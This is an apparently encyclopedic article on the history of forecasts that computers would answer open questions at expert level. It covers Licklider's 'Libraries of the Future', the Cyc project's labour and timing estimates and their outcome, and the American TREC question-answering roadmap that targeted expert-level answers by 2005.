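# Forecasts that computers would soon answer open questions like human experts

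## From finding documents to answering questions

Question answering is the task of answering a question asked in ordinary language, rather than returning a list of documents. Computer scientists have worked on it since about 1960, and people have made predictions about it almost from the start. Researchers, funding agencies, search companies and journalists have predicted that within five years, or ten, or by the end of the century, a machine would answer the kind of question people now take to a specialist, and would give reasons as a specialist does. Some of them named a year, but many did not. The press often promised more than the people building the systems did.

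How accurate these predictions were depends heavily on what counts as an answer, because machines became good at answering some kinds of questions decades before others.

### One subject, three tasks

Someone renewing a mortgage who types "interest rates" into a search engine gets a ranked list of documents, such as the central bank's website, newspaper articles and a lender's advertisement, and has to open them to find the answer. This is document retrieval, a research field since the mid-1950s. The classic method reduces the query to an unordered set of word stems and looks for documents that contain them, which loses much of the query's meaning. Hirschman and Gaizauskas (2001) point out in *Natural language question answering* that most such systems cannot distinguish "Who killed Lee Harvey Oswald?" from "Who did Lee Harvey Oswald kill?"

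Now she asks, "What is the central bank's main rate today?" This is a factoid question, one that a name, a date, a number or a short phrase answers. The program still has to determine that the answer should be a percentage and use this month's page rather than last year's. But there is one right answer, and anyone can check it in a minute without training in economics.

Then she asks her real question, which is whether the rate will rise over the next year, and why. A single phrase can't answer this. An economist would look at inflation, wages, the minutes of the bank's last meeting and government bond prices, find conflicting evidence, and argue for a conclusion with a stated level of confidence. This is an open question, meaning that two competent economists may give different answers that are both good. There is therefore no answer key, and only people who know the subject can judge a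 reply. In what follows, an expert-level answer is one that specialists judge to be as good as another specialist would give, including its reasons.

(An unsolved question is something else: nobody yet has the answer, experts included, as with an unproved conjecture in mathematics. The interest-rate question looks like a borderline case, since nobody knows what the rate will do. But an economist can give an expert-level answer to it this afternoon, and that is the thing most of the forecasters promised.)

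Hirschman and Gaizauskas note that "why" and "how" questions tend to be harder for machines than factoid questions because they require a grasp of causes, which writers usually express in whole clauses or separate sentences rather than in a short phrase that a system could extract. When the material comes from several documents, joining the extracts tends to produce something incoherent, so the system has to compose its own reply. In 2001 the field had mostly not got that far. The Text Retrieval Conference, an annual contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had added a section for question answering in 1999. A slide from NIST's *Question Answering Track* (2001) gives its goal as encouraging research into systems that return answers "rather than document lists". By then the best entrants could answer more than two thirds of the contest's factual questions.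 The same slide mentions a newly written roadmap, in which researchers planned to move from there to expert-level answers in five years.

### Reasoning over stored statements

For most of this history there were two ways to build an answering machine. The older one starts from a knowledge base, a store of statements in a formal language from which a program can draw conclusions. Here is a very small one at work:

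1. For every x: if x is a central bank and x expects inflation above its target, then x will raise its rate.
2. B is a central bank, and B expects inflation above its target.
3. Therefore B will raise its rate.

People typed in the first two lines, a rule and a fact. The program produced the third by replacing x with B, so nobody had to enter it or find it in a document. The first two lines also answer the question "why?", because they are the reasons for the conclusion.

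In 1969 the computer scientist Cordell Green showed how a program that proves theorems could answer "which" questions. To prove that some bank will raise its rate, for example, the program has to find such a bank. If it finds bank B, then B is the answer to "Which bank will raise its rate?" Hirschman and Gaizauskas trace a line of work from this idea, including logic programming.

A knowledge base of any size also needs an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things in a subject and the relations between them. An ontology for banking would record that a central bank is a kind of public institution and that each central bank sets a policy rate for one currency area. A rule about public institutions then applies to central banks without anyone writing it again.

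The first line of the example is false. Central banks sometimes leave the rate alone when inflation is above target, because unemployment is rising or because they think the price rises will be temporary. Each exception needs another rule, those rules have exceptions too, and someone has to write them all down. Someone also has to build the part that translates an English question into the formal language, which was a separate research problem.

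The approach had early success within narrow limits. BASEBALL, a 1961 program, answered questions about one season of American League games. It translated each question into a standard form and ran that form as a query over stored tables, so it could answer questions that required counting, such as "On how many days in July did eight teams play?", even though probably no newspaper had ever reported the answer. LUNAR, built for geologists studying the Apollo moon rocks, was demonstrated at a lunar science convention in 1971. Working geologists asked it questions in their own words, and it answered 90% of those within its subject.

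That last condition matters a great deal. LUNAR's subject was the chemical analysis of lunar rock and soil, and the program held that data in neat tables before anyone asked a question. Both programs computed over tables and did not chain rules together as in the example above, but they show the tradeoff of any hand-built store of knowledge, which gives good answers on the subjects it covers and none on others.

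### Extracting answers from text

The other approach leaves knowledge in ordinary writing and searches there for a passage that contains the answer. Hirschman and Gaizauskas describe a general design for such systems, which the borrower's factoid question can illustrate.

The program first analyses the question. "What is the central bank's main rate today?" calls for a percentage, and the useful search words are "central bank", "main" and "rate". An ordinary search engine, using an index prepared in advance, then narrows millions of documents to a few dozen or a few hundred. The program examines these more closely, labelling the names, dates and quantities in them. It collects the percentages, ranks them by how well the words around each one fit the question, and returns the top one.

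Much of the skill went into the first step. One group sorted some 17,000 real questions into 47 categories by the type of answer needed. Wording alone didn't determine the category, because the answer to "Who discovered America?" is a name, while the answer to "Who was Christopher Columbus?" is what he was famous for. A larger collection of pages also helped, at least when it repeated the same facts. If a hundred pages state the rate in different ways, one of them will probably phrase it much as the question does.

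Such a program never needs to know what an interest rate is, or what happens to a household when it goes up. This hardly matters for factoid questions, but it matters a great deal for "why will it rise?", because the question does not say what type of phrase to look for and the answer may not be in any sentence. A 1970s example comes from the work of Wendy Lehnert, who wrote a program called QUALM to answer questions about short narratives. John orders a hamburger, and it is so burnt that he leaves the restaurant. Any child can say why John did not eat the hamburger, even though the story never states that he did not eat it. The reader infers that from knowing how restaurants work, which a program that only cuts phrases out of text cannot do.

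An open question requires both wide reading and reasoning, and neither approach provided both. A program with a knowledge base could draw conclusions, but only about what people had entered by hand. An extraction program could use anything written down, but it could not conclude anything that nobody had written. Many of the plans behind the forecasts involved combining the two, often through machine reading, the automatic extraction of usable knowledge from ordinary text, which would fill the knowledge base without manual entry. A modest version existed by the late 1980s. Programs built databases from news stories by filling in forms that someone had designed beforehand, for instance with the buyer, target, date and price of each company takeover. Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, were applied to the problem much later and used a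 different method.

### Licklider's library of the year 2000

The ambition to go beyond documents is older than most of these programs. In the early 1960s, librarians worried about the volume of print, and there was talk of a "push-button library". The Council on Library Resources, an American foundation, paid for a study. Its grant of $162,258 was the council's largest of fiscal year 1962, according to *Research on Concepts and Problems of Libraries of the Future* (2020), a note by CLIR, the council's successor. The money went to Bolt Beranek and Newman, a Massachusetts consulting firm, where J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had turned to computing, directed the work. MIT Press published his book *Libraries of the Future* in 1965. *Procognitive Systems* (Smith, 2015) examines the book's funding, reviews and legacy.

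Licklider thought that printed pages were excellent for reading but that a building full of books was a poor way to store and use knowledge, because a book cannot do anything with the information in it. He proposed replacing libraries with "procognitive systems", which would help people acquire and use knowledge. These systems would work mainly with the facts and ideas in documents rather than the documents themselves, so he considered only information that could be rephrased without serious loss. That included nearly all of science and most of law, medicine and business records, but excluded poetry. In one passage, he imagined having the procognitive system of 1994 at his desk in 1964 and using it to investigate whether computers can understand ordinary language.

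This falls some way short of a machine that replies like an expert. Licklider wanted the reader to act somewhat like an executive, who says which operations to carry out on which part of the record, checks whether the result makes sense, and decides what to do next. The machine would search, compare and transform the material, while the reader would still supply the insight. People who later cite him as having predicted machines that answer questions tend to leave out the reader's role.

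He seems to have chosen the year 2000, then thirty-five years away, more as a planning horizon than as a date he had calculated. It was far enough off for him to ask what a reader would want from recorded knowledge without tying the answer to the computers or library budgets of his own day. He also repeated a maxim that people overestimate what one year can bring and underestimate what five or ten can.

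He thought this would first require much larger memories that a program could access at any point, screens that readers could work at directly, and computers that many people could use at once from separate consoles. The software was the harder part. It needed a formal language that could represent what documents assert, programs to translate English into that language, and programs to draw conclusions from the result. There was some basis for this hope in 1965. A survey that year reviewed fifteen programs, all from the previous five years, that answered questions in English. Each was small, but it was reasonable to expect that someone would expand them.

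By 2000 the hardware was well beyond what Licklider had asked for, and the web gave millions of people a console at home, but the software had not arrived. In 2001, Hirschman and Gaizauskas wrote that search engines return ranked lists and "do not deliver answers to the user". Work on programs that understand stories had dwindled through the 1980s and 1990s, and they suspect this was partly because nobody had agreed on how to test such programs. Licklider was right that people would have access to the record by the date he chose, but he was at least a couple of decades early in predicting machines that process what the record says.

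### What makes a forecast checkable

Even that verdict requires some interpretation, because Licklider never said what would count as success. The claim "Computers will soon understand economics" is even harder to judge, because no outcome would force anyone to admit it was wrong.

A better version might be: "By the end of 2005, a program will answer fifty questions like 'Will the rate rise, and why?', chosen by people outside the project. Five economists who do not know which answers came from the program will rate its answers no lower than those of their colleagues." This version includes a capability, a test, a date and a judge, all of which are needed to check a forecast later.

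Forecasters have to specify which kind of question they mean, or success with factoids will be mistaken for success with open questions. They also have to specify the test, because small choices in it change the score. At the Text Retrieval Conference, for example, returning a longish passage that contained the answer proved easier for systems than returning the answer alone, so the same system can look strong or weak depending on how many words the rules allow. LUNAR's 90% would also have been very different if the geologists had asked about an unrelated subject. The forecast needs a fixed date, since forecasters often repeat "within a decade" year after year. An answer key is enough to judge answers to factoids, but open questions need specialist judges, preferably ones who aren't paid by the system's builder.

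People also use the language of prediction for research goals, funding targets and sales claims, which are not forecasts. A research goal is something people want to work towards. NIST's wish for systems that return answers was one, and it would have been sensible even if nobody had expected to fulfil it soon. A funding target names a capability and a date, but the date may depend as much on the length of the grant as on what anyone expects, and applicants have a reason to aim high. A sales claim is about a product that a company sells or is about to launch, and the natural way to check it is to try the product. A forecast is a statement of what someone believes will be true by a certain time, so missing one is better evidence of poor judgement than missing a goal.

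In practice the categories overlap. A research plan may give a date by which its writers clearly expect to succeed, and a company founder may believe every word of the sales pitch. The later sections therefore cover who made each prediction, what sort of document it appeared in, and which of the four elements it had. Licklider's prediction had a date and a broadly defined capability, but no test or judge.

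## Cyc: common sense entered by hand, from 1984

Hand-built programs such as LUNAR answered questions well, but only on one subject. In 1984 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at MCC, an industry research consortium in Austin, Texas, began building Cyc (from "encyclopedia"), a knowledge base that was meant to go beyond any single subject. A team would enter by hand the common sense that people bring to every subject. Lenat expected this to take about ten years, after which the program could learn most of the rest by reading.

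Lenat and his colleagues arrived at the date by guessing how many things a person knows and how many of them one worker could enter in a day, then calculating how many years the work would take. They published the figures, so anyone can redo the calculation.

### Why expert programs needed common sense

The plan grew out of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying if-then rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules could make a program competent at many useful tasks. Feigenbaum had helped build an early example at Stanford, Dendral, which worked out how the atoms in a chemical compound might be joined. For the formula C20H43N, the limits of three-dimensional space alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Each kind of chemical knowledge the team added cut the number, until one remained. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded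 that a program's competence comes mainly from what it knows about its subject, and much less from clever search methods.

These programs made absurd mistakes outside their subject. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagine a program for skin diseases that examines a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and diagnoses measles.

*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) examines how this happens in a single medical rule: if the doctor asks the patient "Do you have x?" and the patient says yes, then the patient has x. Anyone can think of exceptions, but the program can't, because it treats the interview as one more procedure that returns "yes", "no" or "unknown". The paper proposes connecting the interview to general knowledge. Asking is a kind of communicating, which works only if the listener understands the message and the speaker wants to convey it. Answering also requires an accurate memory. Cyc would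 generate the exceptions itself by negating these conditions: the patient misunderstood the question, lied or remembered wrongly. The same statements should work just as well for a rule about job interviews.

Reading requires the same kind of knowledge. Take the sentences "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death, because people live for one continuous stretch of time and news of famous people reaches their rivals. Writers leave out such facts because stating them would insult the reader. A program therefore can't find them in an encyclopedia, even though it needs them to understand one. Lenat argued that people would have to put this missing knowledge in first.

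Lenat and Feigenbaum thought people would not have to enter knowledge by hand forever. Typing speed stays roughly constant, but a program learns from text faster the more it already knows, so the program could take over once reading became faster than typing. But nobody had measured how much common sense there was, or how much a program needed before reading would overtake typing. For the second amount, they guessed that 20% to 50% of what everyone knows would be enough for a program to communicate with people. The guess assumed that useful knowledge is spread evenly over all concepts, which they admitted might not be true.

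### How Cyc stores a fact and reaches a conclusion

At first Cyc used frames, which are records about one concept with named slots for its properties. The first encyclopedia entry the team encoded was on coke, and its frame recorded that coke is a gray solid fuel used in smelting. The team then added what the entry left unsaid, for instance that people usually run an industrial process because its products are worth more than the materials. They moved each statement up to the most general concept for which it held. Almost everything they first wrote about irrigation ended up under "transporting", which made the frames for rain and evaporation quick to write.

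Frames were too limited for statements about other people's beliefs and plans. By the late 1980s the team had moved to CycL, a formal language in which one statement can be about another. A fact in CycL names a relation and the particular things it connects, such as a daughter and her parent. A rule has the same form as the earlier one about central banks: for every x and y, if x is a person and x is a parent of y, then x loves y.

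Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give a worked example. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling, and why? The program has six general statements to work with:

1. People love their children.
2. A person's daughter is one of their children.
3. Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
4. Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
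5. Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
6. When something makes you happy, you smile.

The program assumes that the parent is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. From statements 1 and 2 it concludes that people love their daughters, so this parent loves this girl. The scene description includes that the parent sees her walk and that she has never walked before. Together with statements 3 and 4, these facts imply that the parent knows she has accomplished something significant. By statement 5 the parent is happy, and by statement 6 the parent smiles, which contradicts the assumption. The answer is therefore yes, and these steps are the answer to "why?".

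All six statements have exceptions, so the result is a strong argument but not a proof. Cyc often finds arguments on both sides, and then it generally picks the more specific one. In another of Lenat and Marcus's examples, Fred is a Spaniard, so he probably speaks Spanish at home. But he lives in Vitoria, where (in the example) most people speak Basque, so Cyc picks Basque. An answer to an open question also needs reasons for and against. But an economist deciding whether interest rates will rise has a harder job, because neither side's evidence is simply a special case of the other's.

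Some statements are true in one setting and false in another, so Cyc files each statement in a context, which the team also calls a microtheory. Cyc can name several Jedi in the Star Wars context and answer that there are none in the real-world context, without contradicting itself. Contexts also save work, because statements in the 2023 context don't each have to begin with "In the year 2023", and because a narrow context such as Canadian professional hockey falls under wider ones such as hockey. Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts by 2023.

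### The estimate, redone

The 1985 plan had two phases. A small group of researchers would first encode 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, each of a different type, along with the common sense behind them. Then, from 1988 to 1993, 10 to 50 lightly trained people would add the other 30,000 or so by copying the nearest existing entry and editing it. To enter Britannia metal, for example, they would start from the entry for pewter. Most articles were one paragraph long, and Lenat and colleagues allowed one paragraph per person per day, for a total of about 150 person-years.

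The arithmetic is correct, since 30,000 days of work at 200 working days a year is 150 person-years, or 30 people for five years. The weak point is the assumed pace of one paragraph a day, which depended on the need for new common-sense frames falling sharply. In autumn 1985 each new article still required dozens of them. The team guessed that after the first few thousand articles, this would fall to one new frame for every ten articles. At that rate, 30,000 articles would need about 3,000 new frames, compared with 720,000 at two dozen per article.

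Two years later Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated the total amount of knowledge at about a million frames. They cited three calculations, which they called independent, and rounded each to that figure.

| Basis of the estimate | Calculation | Result when redone |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc's encyclopedia | 30,000 articles × 30 frames | 900,000 |
| Japan's Electronic Dictionary Research project | 200,000 words × one frame for each of "a few" languages | 600,000 for three languages, 1 million for five |
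| Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer | 4 lasting memories an hour from birth to age 21 | about 740,000 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each calculation multiplies something countable by a guess, and Minsky had attended the meetings that produced many of the paper's ideas. His figure also assumes that people form memories at the same rate while asleep. Leaving out eight hours a night reduces it to about 490,000.

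Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that entering the million frames would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and one decade. This meant an average of 20 people, at $250,000 per person-year including equipment and overheads. Each would have to enter 25 frames a day, or about one every twenty minutes. In that time, the worker would have to notice something everybody knows, find its most general form and write it in a formal notation.

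Their dates are less consistent. They expected typing and reading to take about a decade each and to produce "human-level breadth and depth of knowledge". Counting from 1984, typing would end in 1994 and reading in 2004. They spread the full programme, including a last stage of research by the machine, over three decades, but then concluded that it might be possible "this century", which left thirteen years. They did, however, put the date last when they ranked their claims from most to least certain.

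This was still a better forecast than Licklider's, because the 1985 plan included measurements that could count against it. The team planned to track how many new common-sense frames each article needed and whether expert systems improved when connected to Cyc. They wrote that it would be time to rethink the whole project if the first 400 articles were not within reach after a few years. They did not arrange for anyone outside the project to judge the results.

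### Pratt's visit, and the end of the first decade

Halfway through the project, Lenat and Guha (1990) still argued in *CYC: A Midterm Report* that the work might be finished in another five years. Lenat (1995) later recalled that the plan had been for Cyc to start learning from language in the mid-1990s. He added that he and Mary Shepherd had begun "knowing we had little chance of success". The published plans were much more hopeful. The 1985 paper acknowledged that the project might fail in some ways, but the 1987 paper described the necessary breadth of knowledge as "within our grasp".

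In 1994, when the entry of knowledge by hand was supposed to be nearly finished, the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt became one of the few independent experts to test Cyc. He later told Stanford Magazine that in a short session neither its reasoning nor its knowledge had been as good as advertised. According to *CYC: Building HAL*, an essay on a University of New Mexico website, he thought the program impressive as an experiment but somewhat unstable and reliable only within a narrow range, and he never got to ask the questions on the list he had brought. A 2001 mailing-list post, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, also describes the list as hardly touched.

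The visit therefore produced no score. The last two accounts are second-hand, but they agree with Pratt's own verdict. A system about to move from hand-entered knowledge to learning by reading should have been able to attempt a stranger's questions, even if it got many wrong.

The mailing-list writer also considered whether Cyc's growth since Pratt's 1994 visit would have changed the outcome. By 2001 Cyc had 1.4 million assertions (individual statements), about three times as many as in 1994. But its coverage in 1994 had seemed less than a third of what Lenat's reports had led Pratt to expect, so the writer doubted that tripling it would make a qualitative difference. The number of assertions is also a poor guide to progress. According to the post, the team had cut the database to a quarter of its size shortly before the visit by removing redundant statements. On these figures it shrank from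 nearly 2 million assertions to under half a million, supposedly without losing any knowledge.

### Learning by reading

Lenat moved the project to his own company, Cycorp, in 1995, and people continued to enter knowledge by hand. Yuret (1996), in *The binding roots of symbolic AI*, described Cyc as a decade-long effort of two person-centuries, which matches the 1987 budget. Cycorp later took part in a chemistry trial under Project Halo, which is covered in a later section.

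In 2006 Lenat told an audience at Google that Cyc was now learning by mining the web. He also implied that it could answer "Which American city would be most vulnerable to an anthrax attack during summer?" A *New York Times* article on "Web 3.0" reported both claims that November, and Agosti (2006) copied the article to a mailing list in *A Spin-off of open access*. The anthrax question is open, since an answer has to weigh such things as population, weather and hospitals, so an expert-level answer from Cyc would have been remarkable.

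Researchers working on the problem described more modest progress. *A Prototype System that Learns by Reading Simplified Texts* (Forbus, Riesbeck and colleagues, 2007) presented a program at Northwestern University that read simplified texts and used a knowledge base derived from Cyc. *Methods of Rule Acquisition in the TextLearner System* (2009), by Cycorp's own researchers Curtis, Baxter and colleagues, described another prototype, built in a government-funded effort to find out whether learning from text was feasible at all. Lenat's claim at Google may still have been true in a narrow sense, because picking up single facts from web pages is much easier than learning general rules from them, but the 1987 plan needed both.

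By 2023, according to Lenat and Marcus, the project had taken four decades and 2,000 person-years, four times the planned duration and ten times the planned labour. At the 1987 price per person-year, that labour would cost about $500 million. They also report that larger teams generally got less done in total, because the work lost coherence. This undermines the original calculation, which assumed that doubling the staff would halve the time.

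The size of the knowledge base is stronger evidence against the theory than the overrun is. In a column for Cognitive World, Lenat put it at 15 million pieces of knowledge, most of them general statements such as "If you own something, you own all its parts". Lenat and Marcus write of tens of millions. A frame holds several assertions, so these figures can't be compared directly with the million frames of 1987. But ResearchCyc, the version licensed to researchers, had 500,000 concepts and 5 million facts by 2016, or ten facts per concept. At that ratio, a million frames would be about 10 million assertions. Cyc passed that number, so by this rough measure it reached the planned size, but it still did not gain more knowledge by reading than from people typing it in, and people still checked every general statement by hand before it was added.

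The threshold of a million frames may have been too low. Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc's knowledge is "often not deep and broad enough". But if the threshold can rise whenever Cyc reaches it, no result could show that the theory was wrong.

### The critics and Lenat's replies

*Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016) is the most careful outside assessment. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, works on common-sense reasoning and wanted such a resource to exist. He reported that AI researchers on the whole regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure". Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, had called it the most notorious failure in the history of AI. Davis thought the phrasing harsh but found roughly the same opinion even among people who build knowledge bases. Researchers who needed knowledge about the world used Wikipedia or WordNet, a large dictionary database, and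 only a few outside Cycorp used Cyc.

Davis complained that outsiders, himself included, couldn't tell whether Cyc was any good. People wrote its statements by hand, so presumably nearly all of them are true, and checking a sample would reveal little. It would be more useful to know what is missing, but nobody has a list of all common sense to compare it with. Cyc had no particular task on which to measure it, newcomers found it hard to use, and its makers had published an "astonishingly small" number of examples. Thirty-one years after the original plan, Davis asked whether encoding the 400 articles was still a goal, and whether it was close. In Cyc's favour, he pointed out that its customers had kept paying for three decades, but he could not say what that meant without knowing how they used it.

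Speed was also a problem. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum had proposed that intelligent behaviour required no sophisticated reasoning methods beyond those already known, so knowledge was the only bottleneck. But Cyc's general method for drawing conclusions was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out when they reached it. Around 2013 the team quietly turned it off, and Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster as a result. Cyc relies instead on specialised reasoners, each quick at one kind of problem, such as balancing a chemical equation or following a chain of locations. There were 20 of these in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. Lenat called the search for one fast general method a trap. The team had to build the reasoners by hand as well as the knowledge, and the 1987 estimate had not included that work.

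Lenat said that those who abandoned hand-built knowledge were looking for a "free lunch". He had argued since the 1980s that intelligence can't be reduced to a short set of equations and depends mostly on a large amount of detailed knowledge. On this view, Cyc took a long time because there is a lot to know, and faster methods save time by leaving out things a trustworthy system needs.

Lenat and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, made that case at length in 2023. They list sixteen capabilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, including explaining an answer down to the source of each fact, revising beliefs, weighing arguments for and against, and recognising the limits of its own knowledge. They argue that language models produce text that is plausible but not necessarily correct, and do poorly on most of the sixteen. ChatGPT wrote that Romeo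 kills himself at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. It also answered wrongly when asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. Lenat and Marcus repeat the explanation from 1985 that hardly anybody writes such things down because everybody knows them.

These failures were real, but Lenat and Marcus picked them as illustrations, so they don't show how often the chatbots of 2023 failed. The two men did not put the same questions to Cyc for comparison, and they conceded that Cyc handled English much less well than ChatGPT. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, a 2025 paper, accepts much of their criticism of language models but describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm, possibly because the system is closed.

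Their best case for Cyc is a medical project with the Cleveland Clinic. Statistical analysis had found many links between patients' mutations and their diseases, most of them noise. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link. One chain led from a mutation through a protein and about ten further steps to early-onset osteoporosis. It also predicted slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could then look for in the patient records. This resembles a specialist's reasoning, but the account comes from Cyc's own side and includes no success rate.

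Lenat and Marcus wanted to combine Cyc with a language model. Cyc would check the model's statements and supply reasons, and the model would translate ordinary English into CycL. They had tried such a translation with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, using a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date. GPT-3 mistakenly made the date the thing that did the touching. They still thought that correcting such attempts might take less work than having Cyc translate English from scratch. Under the 1987 plan, hand-entered common sense would make reading possible, but by 2023 Lenat hoped that a language model built without it would do the reading for Cyc.

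## The American question-answering roadmap: expert-level answers by 2005

While Cyc's staff were still entering common sense by hand, another group of researchers planned to reach expert-level answers by starting with programs that extracted short answers from news stories and giving them a harder contest every year. *Issues, Tasks and Program Structures to Roadmap Research in Question & Answering* (Burger, Cardie and colleagues, 2003) scheduled five contests at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), from TREC-10 in 2001 to TREC-14 in 2005. The questions in the last one would be "at expert-level".

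The nineteen authors came from universities, companies and government. Ellen Voorhees, who ran TREC's question-answering contest at NIST, was the person best placed to carry out the plan. Steve Maiorano listed a CIA e-mail address. The most advanced of the intended users were information analysts, and NIST noted that by 2001 ARDA, a research office serving the US intelligence agencies, had launched AQUAINT, a programme that funded work on question answering.

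The roadmap was written about five years before its 2005 target, although the available copy is dated October 2003 and later papers cite it under that year. The text describes part of TREC-9, the 2000 contest, as still to come, and NIST was already following the plan in 2001.

### Four kinds of questioner

The committee used an earlier vision statement that sorted questioners into four levels. The roadmap illustrates them with Elián González, the Cuban boy whose custody case was major American news in 2000. A "casual questioner" asks why Elián left the United States. A "template questioner" wants a standard set of facts, here the government's position, so the program has to collect what the immigration service, the Attorney General and other officials said and did. A "cub reporter" asks how the boy became a candidate for immigration, which the program has to split into simpler questions,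 such as how he entered the country, how old he was and what the law offered Cuban refugees. A "professional information analyst" asks how Cuban Americans reacted to the decision, and the program should find every relevant action and statement by any Cuban American, "present or future".

The levels describe who is asking better than they describe how hard the question is. The vision statement's chart matches the casual questioner with simple facts, but the casual question about Elián starts with "why". A good answer would have to cover a court case, a family quarrel and relations with Cuba.

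Other examples show how a program should work out answers that no document contains. For the template questioner, the program adds up deaths in an imaginary country, where two people die on Monday and a family with a small child dies on Friday. To get five, it has to infer that the family had three members. For the cub reporter, it estimates how many American households have a computer. One text reports that two families in three are online, and another that the tax service received 150 million individual returns. The roadmap gives the answer as 90 million, although two thirds of 150 million is 100 million, and the number of tax returns is not the number of households.

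In the most doubtful example, the analyst asks why hackers attacked the computers of the University of California, Santa Barbara. According to one text, American colleges have powerful computers, and according to another, hackers need fast processors to break passwords. The program should conclude that the hackers wanted the university's machines for cracking passwords. This is a reasonable guess, but neither text mentions the attack. An analyst would treat it as a hypothesis and look for evidence, because a program that accepted such guesses as answers could explain almost anything.

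### Five yearly steps

The roadmap's goal for 2001 was for programs to handle questions whose answers were scattered over several documents, such as which South American countries the Pope had visited and when. Some questions would also have no answer in the collection. For example, a program asked when President Kennedy visited Cuba should report that it had found nothing.

The roadmap planned for questions in 2002 to come with context. A program might receive a paragraph about the finances of Amtrak, the American passenger railway, followed by a series of questions including "Should it be privatized?". The roadmap treats this mostly as a test of whether the program can identify "it" as Amtrak and use what it found for the previous question. But whether to privatise a railway is as open a question as any planned for 2005.

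The 2003 contest would require programs to write their own answers, explain ambiguities and justify the result. If asked where the Taj Mahal is, a program would give the location of the Indian monument, then the location of the Atlantic City casino, then a table of restaurants with the same name. If asked how Socrates died, it would reply that he drank poisoned wine and add that anyone who drinks poison is likely to die.

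In 2004, programs would answer questions like "How safe are commercial flights?" by summarising one or more documents. The contest would merge with a separate one for programs that summarise text.

The roadmap gives three examples of the expert questions for 2005, including what the Danes think of the euro and why so many people have been buying four-wheel-drive cars. For the euro question, the program would have Danish polls, European Parliament data on the currency, the relevant laws and politicians' opinions. It would report the polls and explain people's views by setting out the arguments for and against. For the question about cars, it would draw on consumer reports, manufacturers' data and dealers' sales figures.

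The remaining example asks how likely the Federal Reserve is to raise interest rates at its next meeting, which is close to the mortgage borrower's question. The program would look up what the Fed had done in the past at given levels of inflation, employment and share prices, and under given political conditions. It would then predict the next decision and compare it with earlier ones. (A later section covers how machines now do at such forecasts.)

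These questions would cover only a few subjects, chosen by the organisers, who would supply news articles, databases, essays and technical journals on each. Entrants would get practice data and questions several months before the contest. This is still a large claim, but much smaller than Lenat's hope of a program with general human knowledge.

The roadmap does not explain how to grade the answers. If a program gives a 70% chance of a rate rise and the Fed leaves the rate alone, the answer may still have been good, since a 70% forecast should fail three times in ten. Judging it would require either many such forecasts or economists who could assess the reasoning. Burger and colleagues wanted at least three people to judge each answer independently, and they recognised that judging expert answers would require a good command of the subject. They did not say that the judges would be specialists,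 or what the judges should do when specialists disagree.

### Why five years seemed enough

Burger and colleagues' confidence came partly from TREC-8, the first question-answering contest, held in 1999. NIST had set 200 questions and guaranteed that each had an answer somewhere in about 500,000 documents. Burger and colleagues called the result an "unqualified success" but also asked how successful the systems really were, and they saw harder contests as the way to find out. That was a good reason to hold harder contests but little reason to expect systems to pass them, because finding a phrase that is known to exist involves no weighing of evidence.

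The roadmap also schedules the component technologies. It divides the research into twelve areas and 48 subtasks, and marks each subtask for each year as easy, more difficult or advanced. For 2005, it marks 46 of the 48 as advanced. Common-sense reasoning, for example, which Lenat's team had already worked on for nineteen years by 2003, is marked easy for 2003, more difficult for 2004 and advanced for 2005.

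Nearly every row of the schedule climbs one step a year until it reaches the top, which suggests that the authors worked backwards from the deadline. The schedule includes no estimates of labour, cost or past rates of progress, so readers can't check it the way they can check the figures for Cyc.

Burger and colleagues did not think better text extraction would be enough, so they wanted to supplement search with knowledge bases and programs that reason over them. They acknowledged that in an earlier military research programme on crisis management, people had read the texts and encoded both the facts and the questions in a formal language before a program proved the answers. The fifth-year contest therefore depended on unfinished research by others. Burger and colleagues hoped that a successor project would produce ways of building large knowledge bases quickly, and that these might be available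 "in the near future".

The roadmap also assumed that each year's problems would drive research. Each new contest would attract researchers who would vary the task and repeat the tests while the main programme moved on to the next step. An annual contest on factoid questions had already drawn many teams in a similar way. But the plan gave teams only twelve months to absorb each step before the next.

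It seems fair to treat the roadmap as a forecast with a target date that its writers held with limited confidence. It defines the committee's job as deciding "how rapidly we believe technological solutions can be discovered", which is a statement of belief about timing. Other passages sound more like a research goal than a prediction. The roadmap describes its vision statement as "deliberately ambitious" and its evaluation plan as "very ambitious", and points out that such a plan is a good starting point for scaling back. Its target for the end of the fifth year was systems for users whose expectations were "somehow similar" to those of professional analysts.

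### What the contests asked instead

The contest kept up with the plan for about a year.

| Year | New requirement in the roadmap | What the contest asked |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Answers from several documents; questions with no answer | Both, plus a trial of linked questions |
| 2002 | Questions within a context | Still mainly factoid questions |
| 2003 | Written answers with explanations | Factoid, list and definition questions |
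| 2004 | Summaries | Factoid and list questions in series, each ending with a request for other facts |
| 2005 | Expert-level questions | The same kind of series, now also about events; a separate task on relationships |

NIST's *Overview* of the 2001 contest describes a list task, in which systems collected items from several documents, and a context task, in which they had to keep track of people and things across a series of questions. The context task was a year ahead of schedule, but the main task still accepted snippets of text instead of exact answers. In its summary of the year, NIST concluded that it needed better definitions of "context" and "exact answer", which the roadmap had already scheduled as requirements.

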